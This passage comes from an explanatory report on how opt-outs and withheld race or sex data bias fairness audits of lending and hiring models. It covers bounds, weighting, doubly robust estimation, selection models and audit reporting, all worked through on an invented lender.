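| All | 6,400 | 1,400 | 7,800 |
| All whom the model rejects or would have rejected | 640 (10.0%) | 203 (14.5%) | 843 (10.8%) |

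An auditor who looks only at the people who stay finds a false-rejection rate of 10% in both groups and reports no gap. But the rate for all would-be repayers in group B is 14.5%, so the real gap is 4.5 points. The formula gives the same answer for group B: 0.15 × (10% − 40%) = −4.5 points.

The overall rate is off by only 0.8 points because group B is small and most of its members stay. A lender that monitors only the overall rate would have little reason to suspect a problem.

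The measured 10% is correct for the would-be repayers in group B whom the model judged. The model never rejected those 84 people, because an employee decided their cases. But 10% is not the rate the model would produce if it judged everyone, and that rate matters if the lender ends the opt-out, people change their minds, or another lender buys the model. The 84 people may also have accepted a slower decision to avoid a model that would have rejected them. An auditor should therefore say which of the two populations a rate covers.

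Adjusting a model to be fair on incomplete data can leave the residual unfairness described earlier. Goel and colleagues trained several fairness methods on data with missing rows and then tested them. One method, meant to equalise two groups' false-negative rates on the COMPAS reoffending data, left a gap of 0.6 percentage points in the training data and 9.9 points in the test data. Models often do somewhat worse on new data, so the missing rows may not explain the whole increase.

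### Why a huge dataset doesn't help

Adding records doesn't correct a rate if the same kinds of people are still missing. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expressed the error in a form that separates data quality from data quantity.

Let f be the share of people who stay, so that f = 1 − w. Let R be 1 for a person who stays and 0 for a person who leaves, and let G be 1 for a person whom the model rejects (or would have rejected) and 0 otherwise. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) gives the error as the covariance of these two variables divided by f. For yes-or-no variables, the covariance equals f × (1 − f) × (s − l), and dividing by f gives the earlier formula, w × (s − l). Meng instead writes the covariance as a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, which leads to:

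measured rate − true rate = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

- ρ is the correlation between staying and being rejected. It measures how selective the data are.
- √((1 − f) ÷ f) depends only on the share of people who stay. It is zero if everybody does.
- σ is the standard deviation of G, which is √(p × (1 − p)) for a true rate of p. It is largest when p is 50%.

For all would-be repayers at the invented lender, ρ is about −0.10, which is negative because people who stay are less likely to be rejected. For group B alone, ρ is about −0.30, and the formula gives −0.304 × 0.420 × 0.352 = −0.045, the same 4.5 points as before.

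The number of records doesn't appear in the formula. If the lender were ten times as large and nothing else changed, it would have 11,900 would-be repayers in group B who stay, instead of 1,190. The usual 95% margin of error on its 10% rate would shrink from 1.7 points to 0.5, but the rate would still be 4.5 points too low. The larger lender would be more confident in the same wrong figure, a problem Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

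If the lender could randomly choose about 60 of group B's 1,400 would-be repayers and learn how the model treats each of them, its estimate would typically be as accurate as the one from 1,190 self-selected people.

Even a tiny correlation can make estimates much less accurate when the data cover a small part of the population. Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support. With a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

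Opt-outs do less damage here because most people stay. The middle factor in the formula is about 10 when the data cover 1% of the population and 0.42 when they cover 85%. But high coverage does not make selective data harmless. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, warns against assuming that because a 99% sample has almost no error even if it is somewhat biased, the same is true of large samples with lower coverage. If a dataset covers 80% of a large population and ρ is 0.05, its estimates are about as accurate as those from a random sample of 1,600 people, whether the population is one million or a hundred million.

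*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) applies Meng's formula to machine learning and reaches the same conclusion, that more data can't make up for biased sampling. A lender with many opt-outs therefore gains little from more records of people who didn't opt out, and would learn more from a few hundred records of people who did.

### The worst case

The lender doesn't know ρ or l, because both depend on the missing scores. It can still calculate worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest values a rate could take whatever the missing records contain.

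The calculation for approval rates is the same as the earlier one for English maternity statistics. Suppose the model approves 80% of the people in group A who stay in the data and 75% of those in group B. The true approval rate is then between 76% and 81% in group A, and between 63.8% and 78.8% in group B.

False-rejection rates are harder, because the lender doesn't know how many of the people who left would repay. A person who wouldn't repay doesn't count towards the rate at all. The extremes therefore occur when everyone who left would repay, and the model would have rejected all of them or none of them:

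| | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, 400 people left | 608 ÷ (6,080 + 400) = 9.4% | (608 + 400) ÷ (6,080 + 400) = 15.6% |
| Group B, 300 people left | 119 ÷ (1,190 + 300) = 8.0% | (119 + 300) ÷ (1,190 + 300) = 28.1% |

Group B's rate could be anywhere from 7.6 points below group A's, if B's rate is at its lowest and A's at its highest, to 18.7 points above it, if B's is at its highest and A's at its lowest. The auditor who measured no gap can't tell from these bounds which group the model treats worse.

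A real lender knows even less, because of selective labels. The model rejected 425 of the 1,700 people who stayed in group B. The example assumes the lender knows that 119 of them would have repaid, but a real lender wouldn't know whether any of them would have. The false-rejection rate among people who stay could then be anything from 0% to 28.4%. Adding the 300 people who left raises the upper limit to 40.4%. In this example, the lender's own rejections cause more uncertainty than the opt-outs do.

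### Narrowing the range

The worst case is rarely plausible. It would be strange if all 300 people who left group B were going to repay and the model would have rejected every one of them. An auditor can get a narrower range by assuming a limit on how far the rate among people who leave differs from the rate among those who stay:

| Assumed largest difference within each group | Lowest possible gap (B minus A) | Highest possible gap |
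|---|---|---|
| 10 points | −2.6 points | +2.6 points |
| 20 points | −3.2 points | +4.6 points |
| 30 points | −3.9 points | +6.7 points |
| No limit | −7.6 points | +18.7 points |

These ranges can be wrong if the actual difference exceeds the assumed limit. The actual difference in group B is 30 points. An auditor who assumed a maximum of 10 would conclude that the gap can't exceed 2.6 points, when it is 4.5.

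The limit should come from evidence, and a lender that scored everyone before it introduced the opt-out can use how much the false-rejection rate varied between kinds of applicants. Suppose the model used to reject 10% of all applicants who would have repaid, but 35% of those with irregular incomes. If people with irregular incomes now opt out most often, a limit of 10 points is too low.

The auditor can also calculate what rejection rate among would-be repayers who opted out would change the audit's conclusion. Suppose the lender would investigate any gap of more than 3 points. If 15% of group B's would-be repayers opt out, and those who opt out in group A resemble those who stay, the gap exceeds 3 points when the model would reject more than 30% of those who opted out in group B. People who know the applicants may find it easier to judge whether 30% is plausible than to choose a limit in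 advance.

New data can narrow the range without such an assumption, and scores help more than outcomes. In an earlier example, employees approved 200 of the 300 people who left group B, and 160 of those repaid. Excluding the 40 who didn't repay lowers the highest possible rate only from 28.1% to 26.1%. If instead shadow scoring were legal and the model rejected 138 of the 300, the range would shrink to between 8.8% and 19.4%, even without outcomes for any of the 300. This is a good reason to ask people who opt out for permission to score them for testing only.

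A more formal approach uses what an auditor knows about how people drop out of the data. In *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling*, Zhu, Galhotra and colleagues (2022) ask the user to draw a diagram of which factors affect whether a record is present. Their method calculates the range of fairness gaps across every full population that fits the diagram, the remaining records and any outside statistics. Outside statistics, such as the ages of all applicants, can narrow the range. Zhu and colleagues also show that whether selective data make a model unfair depends on what drives the selection.

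The range is guaranteed to contain the true gap only if the diagram is right. A lender that believes age and region explain all its opt-outs will get a narrow range. If people also opt out because they expect to lose their jobs, that range may not contain the true gap.

### People who stay but withhold their race or sex

When some people accept the model's decision but decline to state their race or sex, each group's rate covers only the members who answered. The same formula gives the error in that rate, where w is the share of the group that didn't answer.

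When only group membership is missing, the error in a fairness audit is easier to bound than when people opt out, because the auditor still knows what the model decided about each person. Each person also belongs to only one of the groups being compared, so assigning someone to one group rules out counting them in the other, which further limits the error.

New York City requires an independent audit at least once a year of software that substantially helps an employer choose among candidates. Under *The Rules of the City of New York*, the auditor must calculate the share of each sex, each race and each combination of the two that the software selects, then divide each share by the highest share to get the impact ratio. The auditor leaves people whose sex or race is unknown out of these calculations but must state how many there are.

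In the city's own example, the software selected 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), an impact ratio of 0.98 for women. Another 250 people had an unknown sex or race. Suppose that all 250 lacked a recorded sex and that the software selected 119 of them, roughly the same share as of everyone else. There are two extreme cases:

- If the 119 were all men and the other 131 all women, women's selection rate divided by men's would be 0.81.
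- If the 119 were all women and the other 131 all men, it would be 1.18.

Each sex's ratio stays at or above 0.8 whatever possible number of selected people replaces 119. A common US rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The published count of unknowns is therefore enough to make the comparison between the sexes informative.

Missing race data can leave a small group's selection rate very uncertain. In the same example, the software selected 18 of 41 Native American applicants (44%). If the 250 people all lacked a recorded race and the software selected 119 of them, the true rate for Native American applicants could be anywhere from 10% to 86%. Readers of a real audit can't calculate these limits exactly, because the rule requires only the number of unknowns, not how many of them the software selected. Employers could add that figure with almost no effort.

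The auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify doing so and still publish the category's size and selection rate. Withheld answers can push a group below 2%. For example, a group that makes up 2.2% of applicants falls to just under 2% of the data if 15% of its members and 5% of everyone else don't answer.

### Opt-outs that New York's rule doesn't count

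The rule counts unknowns only among people whom the software assessed, so anyone who avoided the software is missing from both the calculations and the count of unknowns. With the invented lender's approval rates, an employer would publish an impact ratio of 75% ÷ 80% = 0.94 for group B, and readers could not tell that 15% of the group was missing. If the auditor included the people who opted out, the ratio could be anything from 0.79 to 1.04.

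The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the rule. Its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), prohibits auditors from using software to infer people's race or sex. This prevents an employer from filling the gaps with guesses that could be biased, but also rules out a method that could sometimes reduce the error. An employer with too little data may use other employers' records or test data instead. If the audit uses test data, DCWP requires only that the auditor explain why and where the data came from.

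Several employers can also share an audit of their pooled records. If one employer has many more opt-outs or unknowns than the others, the pooled figures may hide it. An employer that relies on a shared audit should therefore publish its own opt-out and non-disclosure rates alongside the pooled results.

### Asking candidates to donate their data

The GDPR generally prohibits European employers from processing data about ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for detecting bias while a developer trains and tests a high-risk system. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) interprets this exception as not covering monitoring after the system is in use. On that reading, employers would have to rely on explicit consent, which job applicants may not feel free to refuse.

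He and colleagues worked with the job platform InfoJobs on a way to get valid consent. Once candidates know the result of their application, they can give their details to an independent organisation instead of the employer. That organisation splits each answer into two numbers, neither of which reveals the answer on its own. For example, if the code for a candidate's ethnicity is 3, the organisation might pick the random number 5,214, send 5,217 to the employer and keep −5,214. The two numbers add up to 3, but a technique called secure multi-party computation lets the two organisations calculate group totals without either seeing that sum. Candidates who don't give their details get a dummy code, so the employer can't tell who took part.

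The researchers tested the calculations on 1.78 million applications from about 688,000 candidates, using the age and gender that some candidates had already given the platform, InfoJobs, which also acted as the independent organisation. The full calculation took about 46 minutes, so the method is practical on a large scale. The test wasn't designed to show whether people who donate their data resemble those who don't.

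That question matters because the calculations leave out everyone who doesn't donate data. He and colleagues suggest publishing a confidence interval based on the number of donors, but that interval accounts only for chance variation. Meng's formula implies that more donors would narrow the interval without necessarily making it more accurate.

Asking candidates to donate their data after the decision puts less pressure on them, but the decision may then affect who donates. Suppose an employer hires 200 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. Half of the hired men and half of the rejected men donate, compared with 60% of the hired women and 30% of the rejected women. The donors include 120 hired and 240 rejected women, so the audit finds a hiring rate of 33% for women and 20% for men, although the true rate is 20% for both.

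An auditor could detect this problem because the employer knows the result of every application. The employer hired 20% of all candidates but 26% of the donors. Comparing the two rates inside the secure calculation would show that donors differ from candidates overall, without revealing who the donors are. The comparison can't show which group caused the difference, and matching rates wouldn't prove that the donors are representative.

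### Who would donate

*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 833 job seekers in Europe, which found some evidence that minorities are less reluctant than others to share their data. He and colleagues' discussion of missing data uses the opposite pattern as an example. The researchers deliberately included more non-white respondents than a typical sample would. Respondents rated how acceptable they found various ways of collecting data for fairness audits, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100% scale.

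| Feature of the data collection | Average acceptance by group |
|---|---|
| Anonymised and encrypted data, without further protection | White 73.6%, non-white 80.2% |
| A commercial company stores the data | White 54.0%, non-white 60.9% |
| No payment | Under 45: 39.0%, 45 and over: 46.4% |
| A $5 gift card | Under 45: 81.2%, 45 and over: 73.7% |

The payment figures suggest that the terms of a request can change who agrees to it. Older people were more willing than younger people to donate data without payment, but less willing with a $5 gift card. An employer that started paying donors might collect more data but also change the donors' age mix, so its audits from before and after payment began wouldn't be comparable.

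The respondents rated imaginary requests rather than making real donations. They were also paid to take surveys, so they may be unusually comfortable with sharing information. The survey is a good reason not to assume that minorities will be under-represented, but an employer can't use it to predict how many of its own candidates will donate.

### How missing labels affect an audit's recommendation

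Auditors may also recommend ways to reduce the gaps they measure. In Tomar's experiment, described earlier, hiding race and sex labels changed the recommended fix less often than rerunning the audit with a different random seed and sample. This remained true when labels were much more likely to be missing for some groups than for others. In the harshest of these tests, one large group kept 10% of its labels and every other group kept 2.5%. The recommendation changed 44.6% of the time, compared with 53.8% for a rerun with all the labels.

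The rate was higher only when Tomar hid every label. The recommendation then appeared to change 60.2% of the time, but without labels, two of the candidate fixes produced the same model as no fix. Ties between these identical models were broken alphabetically, and the resulting choice was counted as a change. When Tomar treated them as one model, the rate fell to 43.7%.

Auditors still need labels to measure gaps between groups, but if an audit's recommendation changes after some people withhold their details, the change may be random variation. Before blaming the missing labels, the auditor should rerun the audit on the same kind of data to see how much the recommendation varies by chance.

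### What an audit report should state

Tomar proposes nine items that every audit report should contain when demographic data are incomplete. They include how many labels are missing, whether some groups are missing more than others, how much the results change in an ordinary rerun, and which combination of race and sex fares worst. These items concern people the model scored, so an organisation with an opt-out also needs to account for the people who weren't scored.

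For the invented lender, the main entries would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | 10,000 applicants, of whom the model scored 9,300 and 700 took the human route |
| Opt-out rates | Group A: 5% (400 of 8,000). Group B: 15% (300 of 2,000) |
| Withheld race or sex | Nobody in this example. Otherwise, the number of people and how many the model approved |
| False-rejection rate among people who stay | Group A: 10.0% (608 of 6,080). Group B: 10.0% (119 of 1,190) |
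| Worst-case bounds for all applicants | Group A: 9.4% to 15.6%. Group B: 8.0% to 28.1%. Gap: −7.6 to +18.7 points |
| Range under a stated limit | Gap of −3.9 to +6.7 points if people who leave and stay differ by at most 30 points in each group |
| Assumptions | The evidence for the 30-point limit, and how the lender knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid |

An audit report should give counts as well as percentages, so that readers can recalculate the bounds under other assumptions. If the auditor reweighted the data to make up for missing people, the report should give the figures before and after reweighting. Anyone who both opts out and withholds their race or sex needs a separate row, since the lender can't include them in any group's opt-out rate.

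He and colleagues warn that worst-case bounds may be too wide to act on. A company could also misuse them by claiming that its model is fair because a range of −7.6 to +18.7 includes zero. The range doesn't support that claim, because it also includes large gaps. Publishing the narrower range and the evidence for its limit makes the claim harder to defend, since critics can then challenge the limit directly.

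The organisation should plan for these figures before it collects any data. Mourby (2025), in *The 'DPIA+'*, argues that the data protection impact assessments required by the GDPR should assess the risk of discrimination for each group. Mourby's main example is the NHS Covid-19 Data Store, which helped the government decide where to send staff and equipment during the pandemic. The published assessment contained no sign that anyone had considered bias in the underlying data, although someone may have. For a model with an opt-out, the assessment is a natural place to decide how to record each person's group, whether to ask people who opt out for permission to score them, and what opt-out rate would trigger a review.

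## Correcting for people who opted out

Worst-case bounds require no assumptions about the people who opted out, but they are often too wide to act on. Narrowing them requires assumptions about those people. Which ones a lender can reasonably make depends on whether it still knows the features of each person who opted out, only totals for all applicants, or very little about why anyone opted out.

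### When the lender still has their features

Suppose the invented lender records whether each applicant's credit file is short or long. In group B, people with short files opt out far more often, and the model rejects them far more often too.

| Group B, people who would repay | Short file | Long file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Leave | 180 | 30 | 210 |
| Stay | 220 | 970 | 1,190 |
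| Stay, and the model rejects them | 102 (46.4%) | 17 (1.8%) | 119 (10.0%) |

**Weighting** counts each person who stayed in the data more heavily if similar people were more likely to leave. Of the 400 people with short files, 220 stay, so each counts as 400 ÷ 220 = 1.82 people. Of the 1,000 people with long files, 970 stay, so each counts as 1,000 ÷ 970 = 1.03. The weighted number of rejections is about 203 out of 1,400, or 14.5%, which is the actual false-rejection rate. Without weighting, the rate calculated from the records is 10%.

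In general, let G again be 1 for a person the model rejects and 0 otherwise, and let π(x) be the chance that someone with features x stays. Then, adding up over the would-be repayers who stay:

weighted rate = sum of (G ÷ π(x)) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ π(x))

With many features, the lender estimates π(x) by fitting a model that predicts who stays.

Weighting gives the right answer if the model would reject people who leave as often as it rejects people with the same features who stay, as in the example. But suppose the model would reject 60% of the people with short files who left, perhaps because their incomes are also irregular. The true rate would then be about 16.3%, but weighting would still give 14.5%. The table would look the same, because the model never scored the people who left.

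The lender can detect some failures of weighting. If only 20 of the 400 people with short files had stayed, each would count as 20 people, and the lender's 990 remaining records would give estimates no more precise than those from about 217 equally weighted records. If none had stayed, no weighting of the remaining records could represent them. The lender should also check that the weighted records have the same average features as all applicants.

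A real lender can't count the 400 and the 1,000, because it doesn't know who would repay. It can use counts of all applicants instead, which give the same weights if, among people with the same kind of file, would-be repayers opt out as often as would-be defaulters. The lender also has selective labels, meaning it sees repayment only for people it approves, so the weights must also account for the chance of approval. Below a strict cut-off that chance is zero, and the lender needs outcomes from below the cut-off, for example from appeals or a few random approvals.

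**Predicting the missing outcomes** is the alternative to weighting. As in reject inference by extrapolation, the lender gives everyone a predicted probability of repaying, μ(x). Coston and colleagues derive a formula for average scores among people with the same true outcome. Applied to rejections, it becomes:

false-rejection rate of a group = sum of (μ(x) × G) ÷ sum of μ(x), over everyone in the group

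Each applicant is weighted by their probability of repaying. If three applicants have probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, and the model rejects only the last, the share of would-be repayers it rejects is 0.5 ÷ 2.2, or about 23%.

The formula needs the model's decision for every applicant. A lender that is not allowed to score people who opted out can predict those decisions from similar people who stayed. For group B, it would predict that the model rejects 46.4% of the 180 people with short files and 1.8% of the 30 with long ones, or 84 rejections in all. This again gives 14.5%. The two methods agree exactly here because there is only one feature, with two values. With dozens of features they can differ, since the first relies on accurately predicting who stays and the second on accurately predicting the model's decisions.

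Predictions fail if people who opt out repay more or less often than their features suggest. Outcomes from the human route can reveal such a difference. Suppose the lender predicts that 80% of its borrowers on the human route will repay, but only 65% do. Employees presumably tried to pick the safer applicants, which should have pushed the figure above 80%. The shortfall suggests that people who opted out are riskier than similar people who stayed.

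**Doubly robust estimation** combines the two methods. The lender starts from a prediction m(x) of how likely the model is to reject each person, then uses the weighted errors of those predictions among people who stay to correct the average. With S equal to 1 for people who stay and 0 for people who leave:

estimate = average over everyone of [m(x) + (S ÷ π(x)) × (G − m(x))]

Suppose the lender wrongly predicts a 10% rejection rate for everyone in group B. Among people with short files who stay, it expects 22 rejections and sees 102, an error of 80, which weighting raises to 145. Among people with long files who stay, it expects 97 and sees 17, an error of −80, or −82 after weighting. The weighted errors add up to 63 extra rejections among 1,400 people, or 4.5 points. Adding these to the predicted 10% gives an estimate of 14.5%, despite the bad predictions. If the predictions are right and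 the weights are wrong, the errors cancel out within each kind of file, and the estimate is again 14.5%.

The estimate is therefore right if either model is right, which is useful when a lender is unsure how to model opt-outs. It can still be wrong if the people who left differ from those who stayed in ways the data doesn't record. For example, if the true rejection rate among people with short files who left is 60%, both models are wrong in the same way.

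### A test against known answers

Researchers can seldom check these methods, because they don't have the missing answers. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) examines an exception, a survey that Norway's national statistics agency carried out after the lockdown of March 2020. The agency invited a random sample of adults, and 47.4% completed the survey. It also linked the sample to government registers, so the researchers knew the jobs and earnings of people who never answered.

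According to the registers, 65% of participants had been employed before the lockdown, compared with 57% of the population. Weighting by facts about each person's municipality barely changed the errors. Weighting by individual age, sex, immigration status and schooling had a larger effect, but often increased the errors. In the group with the highest participation, it raised the error in the share of people who had lost their jobs from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points, when the true share was 9.1%. The researchers also adjusted for the same facts using machine learning and several other methods, but large errors remained.

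A lender is in a better position because opt-outs usually remove far fewer people than the survey lost, and a credit file is more closely related to repayment than schooling is to losing a job in a pandemic. Still, the study shows that adjusting for a reasonable list of features can make an estimate worse, so a lender should report its unweighted figures too.

### When only totals remain

If the lender has erased the records of people who opted out, it may still know how many applicants of each kind it had. Statistical agencies often publish similar totals for whole populations. The lender can weight its remaining records to match these totals.

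If it kept a count of short and long files, the weights are the same as before. With separate totals for several traits, it can use raking, which adjusts the weights to match each total in turn. Matching the second total disturbs the match to the first, so the steps are repeated until all the totals match.

Raking can miss people who leave because of a combination of traits. Suppose 1,000 applicants include 250 in each of the four combinations of self-employed or not and short file or not. If 100 self-employed people with short files leave, that combination falls from 25% of the applicants to 17% of the remaining records. Raking to the separate totals for self-employment and short files brings it back up to only 22%. To detect such a failure, the lender can leave one known total out of the raking and check whether the weighted records reproduce it.

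Lewis and Hardelid pointed out that weighting for England's health opt-outs ideally needs detailed data on who opted out, by age, sex, deprivation and area, which the NHS did not publish at the time. A lender can plan ahead by recording how many people with each trait opted out, ideally for combinations of traits, before it erases any data.

Multiple imputation, a standard remedy for missing data, doesn't solve this problem. An analyst fills each gap several times with plausible values based on the rest of the record, then combines the results. If a record lacks only an income, the person's job and age help predict it, but a deleted record leaves no such information. Imputing 210 blank records for group B would draw only on the people who stayed, so the estimate would remain near 10%. Lewis and Hardelid warn that imputation may even add to the bias.

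### An upper bound from partial information

Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, offer a method for cases between these two. The analyst has full data on at least one trait that affects who is in the records, such as age, for both the records and the target population. For every other variable, the analyst knows only the population's average and variance. The method then gives a ceiling on the model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, in the target population:

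average loss in the target population ≤ average over people who stay of (w × φ × loss)

- w is the usual weight for the known traits: their share of the target population divided by their share of the people who stay.
- φ allows for the other traits that affect who leaves. It compares how common a person's combination of features and outcome is among all people who stay with the same known traits, and how common it is at the worst value of the other traits. Dividing the second figure by the first gives φ.

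Suppose age is the known trait and self-employment is the other one. Among people of a certain age who stay, the model wrongly rejects 5% overall, 20% of the self-employed and 2% of employees. If all these errors involve the same combination of features and outcome, their φ is 20 ÷ 5 = 4, and the ceiling for that age is 20%, the error rate the model would have if everyone of that age in the population were self-employed.

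The method finds the other traits by looking for those that help explain why the averages among people who stay differ from the population's. It requires that people who leave have the same features and outcomes as people who stay when they match on every trait that affects leaving. It also requires every kind of person in the population to appear in the records. A trait that the lender never recorded, such as an expectation of losing a job, can still make the bound invalid.

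Liu and colleagues tested the bound on data from All of Us, a US health research programme. They started with 255,612 participants, removed some by a simulated process, trained models on the rest and compared each bound with the model's actual loss on everyone. The bound held in 97% of the tests. Allowing for a small tolerance, weighting by the known traits gave a figure at or above the actual loss in 82% of tests, and raking did so in 79%.

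On average, the weighted estimate was 0.01 below the actual loss and the bound was 0.06 above it, so these percentages don't mean that the bound was more accurate. Weighting estimates the loss itself, so it should often come out slightly too low. Someone who wants the best single estimate could reasonably prefer weighting here. The bound suits a lender that wants to know how bad its model could be before using it more widely.

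Liu and colleagues also treated MIMIC-IV, a collection of records from one Boston hospital, as the incomplete data and All of Us as the target population. Here the selection was real, and nobody knew exactly how it worked. For models that predict high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound came close to the actual loss and did much better than the other methods. For a model that predicts deaths in hospital, the bound indicated worse performance outside that hospital, but there were no data to confirm this. All of Us participants are volunteers, so they are an imperfect stand-in for the US population.

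Warning signs include little overlap between the people who stay and the population, and very large weights for a few people. With small samples the bound can be too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. The bound also covers the whole population, and Liu and colleagues suggest bounds for subgroups as future work, so an auditor can't simply apply the published results to the gap between groups A and B.

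### Randomised notices

If people opt out for reasons the lender never recorded, the lender needs what economists call an instrument, something that changes whether people opt out but has no other effect on the outcome. The lender could create one by randomly sending each applicant one of two complete and lawful opt-out notices, one of which describes the human route more prominently.

The notices can first be used to test whether leaving is related to the model's decisions. Random assignment makes the two sets of applicants alike, so if there is no relation, people who stay should have the same rejection rate under both notices. The Norwegian survey included a similar test, in which the agency randomly offered people different chances of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Participation was 45.7% among people offered nothing and about 51.6% among those offered the best chances. In the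 first group, 7.5% of participants had applied for unemployment benefit, compared with 10.4% in the second. The researchers found no sign that the offer changed people's answers, so the difference came from who chose to take part.

Participants who had the best chances of winning were also less representative in some ways. Their employment rate before the lockdown was 10.8 percentage points above the population's, a larger gap than for participants who were offered nothing, so a higher participation rate does not guarantee better data.

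The notices can also show how the model treats the people whose choice they change. Suppose 90% of would-be repayers in group B stay under the plain notice, and the model rejects 12% of them. Under the prominent notice 80% stay, and the model rejects 9%. Then:

rate among people who stay only under the plain notice = (0.90 × 12% − 0.80 × 9%) ÷ (0.90 − 0.80) = 36%

This holds if the prominent notice doesn't persuade anyone to stay who would otherwise have left. The estimate is very imprecise for a small lender, with a margin of error of about 30 percentage points if there are 700 would-be repayers under each notice. The calculation also gives no information about the 10% who would leave whichever notice they saw.

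### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed a way to extend the estimate to everyone. In Heckman's model, people stay if a hidden inclination to stay exceeds some threshold, and this inclination may be correlated with the hidden part of their outcome. Both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In the simplest case, with no other features:

average among people who stay = average among everyone + c × λ(p)

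Here p is the share of people who stay, and c measures how strongly the inclination to stay is related to the outcome. λ(p) is the height of the bell curve at the threshold, divided by p. It is 0 when everyone stays, 0.11 when 95% stay and 0.27 when 85% stay.

Suppose the average model score is 61.1 under a notice that keeps 95% of people and 62.7 under one that keeps 85%. Solving the two resulting equations gives a c of about 10 and an average score of about 60 for all applicants. A lender with a single notice couldn't solve for both unknowns because it would have only one equation.

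Analysts can fit the model without an instrument if they have other features, but the result then depends heavily on the assumed bell curve. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs, 2026) uses a selection model whose main version has no separate instrument. The estimated correlation between reluctance to respond and the answers ranged from almost zero to about 0.5 across questions. The method worked well in simulations, but simulations can't show that real people's reasons for not responding fit the model. The paper presents its correction for life satisfaction as an illustration of how sensitive the results are, which is a sensible way to treat any such estimate.

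Heckman's model can be badly wrong even with a good instrument. With the randomised offers in the Norwegian survey as the instrument, it estimated employment before the lockdown at 83%. The true figure was 57%, and the uncorrected estimate was 65%. A version that replaced the bell curve with a straight line gave 77%. Worst-case bounds of 30% to 83% contained the true figure but were too wide to be informative.

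Dutz and colleagues traced the failure to two kinds of non-participants, those who saw the invitation and declined and those who probably never saw it. People who took part because of the offer had higher employment than those who would have taken part early anyway, but people who took part only after a reminder had lower employment. The standard model treats all non-participants as people who saw the invitation and were too reluctant to take part. A model that separated the two kinds gave ranges containing the true value for five of six outcomes, but the researchers had to assume that 40% of people never saw the invitation, along with several other conditions.

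An opt-out should suffer less from this problem, because people who never read the notice stay in the data. The lender also has to extrapolate much less. In the example with the two notices, replacing the bell curve with a straight line changes the estimated average score only from 60.0 to 60.3. But people who opt out may still have very different motives. If a prominent notice mainly attracts people who object to automation on principle, the lender learns little from it about people who leave because they expect a low score. A lender could check for this with a second instrument, such as a randomly varied waiting time on the human route. If the two instruments produce clearly different estimates, the simple model is wrong.

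### When the instrument is weak

An instrument that barely changes who opts out is of no use. Two survey studies show how much an instrument's strength can vary. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) examined a survey that had randomised whether people got an advance postcard, the length of the study's title, the position of the political questions and whether a cash incentive was visible. Together these had no detectable effect on who responded (p = 0.418), so the researchers used another method. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), incentives and reminders raised completion of a survey of researchers from about 1.9% to 4.5%, mostly because of the reminders. The effect is clear, but a correction based on it must still extrapolate to the more than 95% who never answered.

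Reminders can serve as instruments too. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2024) shows how to use the full history of requests and responses this way. Randomising only the total number of requests isn't enough if people's willingness to respond changes over time. If a lender asks opted-out people for permission to test the model on them, it should therefore store the date of every request and reply. In California, it should first check whether the rule against asking people to consent to the technology again for 12 months also prohibits reminders.

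Lenders may also be tempted to pick whichever notice keeps the most people in their data. In an experiment described in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (2023), people asked for 14–22% less money for their Facebook data when sharing was the default. Presenting the choice in the way that collects the most data can make the data less representative if it mainly sways people who already care little about privacy, or more representative if it brings in nearly everyone. A lender has to measure which of these happens.

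### Differences between employees

On the human route, the lender can use the assignment of cases to employees as an instrumental variable. If the lender assigns cases at random and some employees approve more people than others, the assignment changes whose repayment the lender sees but not who would repay. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* sets out what a lender can learn from this.

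Suppose two employees each decide 100 similar cases. The lenient one approves 90 people, of whom 66 repay. The strict one approves 60, of whom 48 repay. The lender wants to know how many of 100 such applicants would repay if it approved them all. Each employee's cases give a range:

- From the lenient employee's cases, at least 66 would repay, and at most 66 + 10 = 76.
- From the strict employee's cases, at least 48 would repay, and at most 48 + 40 = 88.

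Both ranges must contain the answer, so it lies between 66 and 76. If the highest lower limit exceeded the lowest upper limit by more than chance could explain, that would mean the assignment was not random.

An exact answer requires a further assumption. It holds, for example, if the unrecorded facts that employees use have nothing to do with repayment, or if they raise or lower every employee's chance of approving by the same amount. The formula for two employees is then:

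repayment rate = difference in approved people who repay ÷ difference in approvals = (66 − 48) ÷ (90 − 60) = 60%

But 60% is below the lower limit of 66%, so the extra assumption must be false here. The strict employee is evidently better at picking people who repay.

The researchers tested these methods on 10,459 home loans with known repayment. They simulated ten loan officers who used an unrecorded factor, and hid the outcomes of the loans these officers would have declined. Weighting by recorded features did about as well as no correction. Training a model to do well in the worst case within the ranges did best, even when the assumption behind the exact formula was true. This may be because the formula divides by a quantity that is hard to estimate.

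When applied to opt-outs, this method corrects only for the employees' choices, so the lender still has to combine the result with data on people who don't opt out.

### Sensitivity analysis

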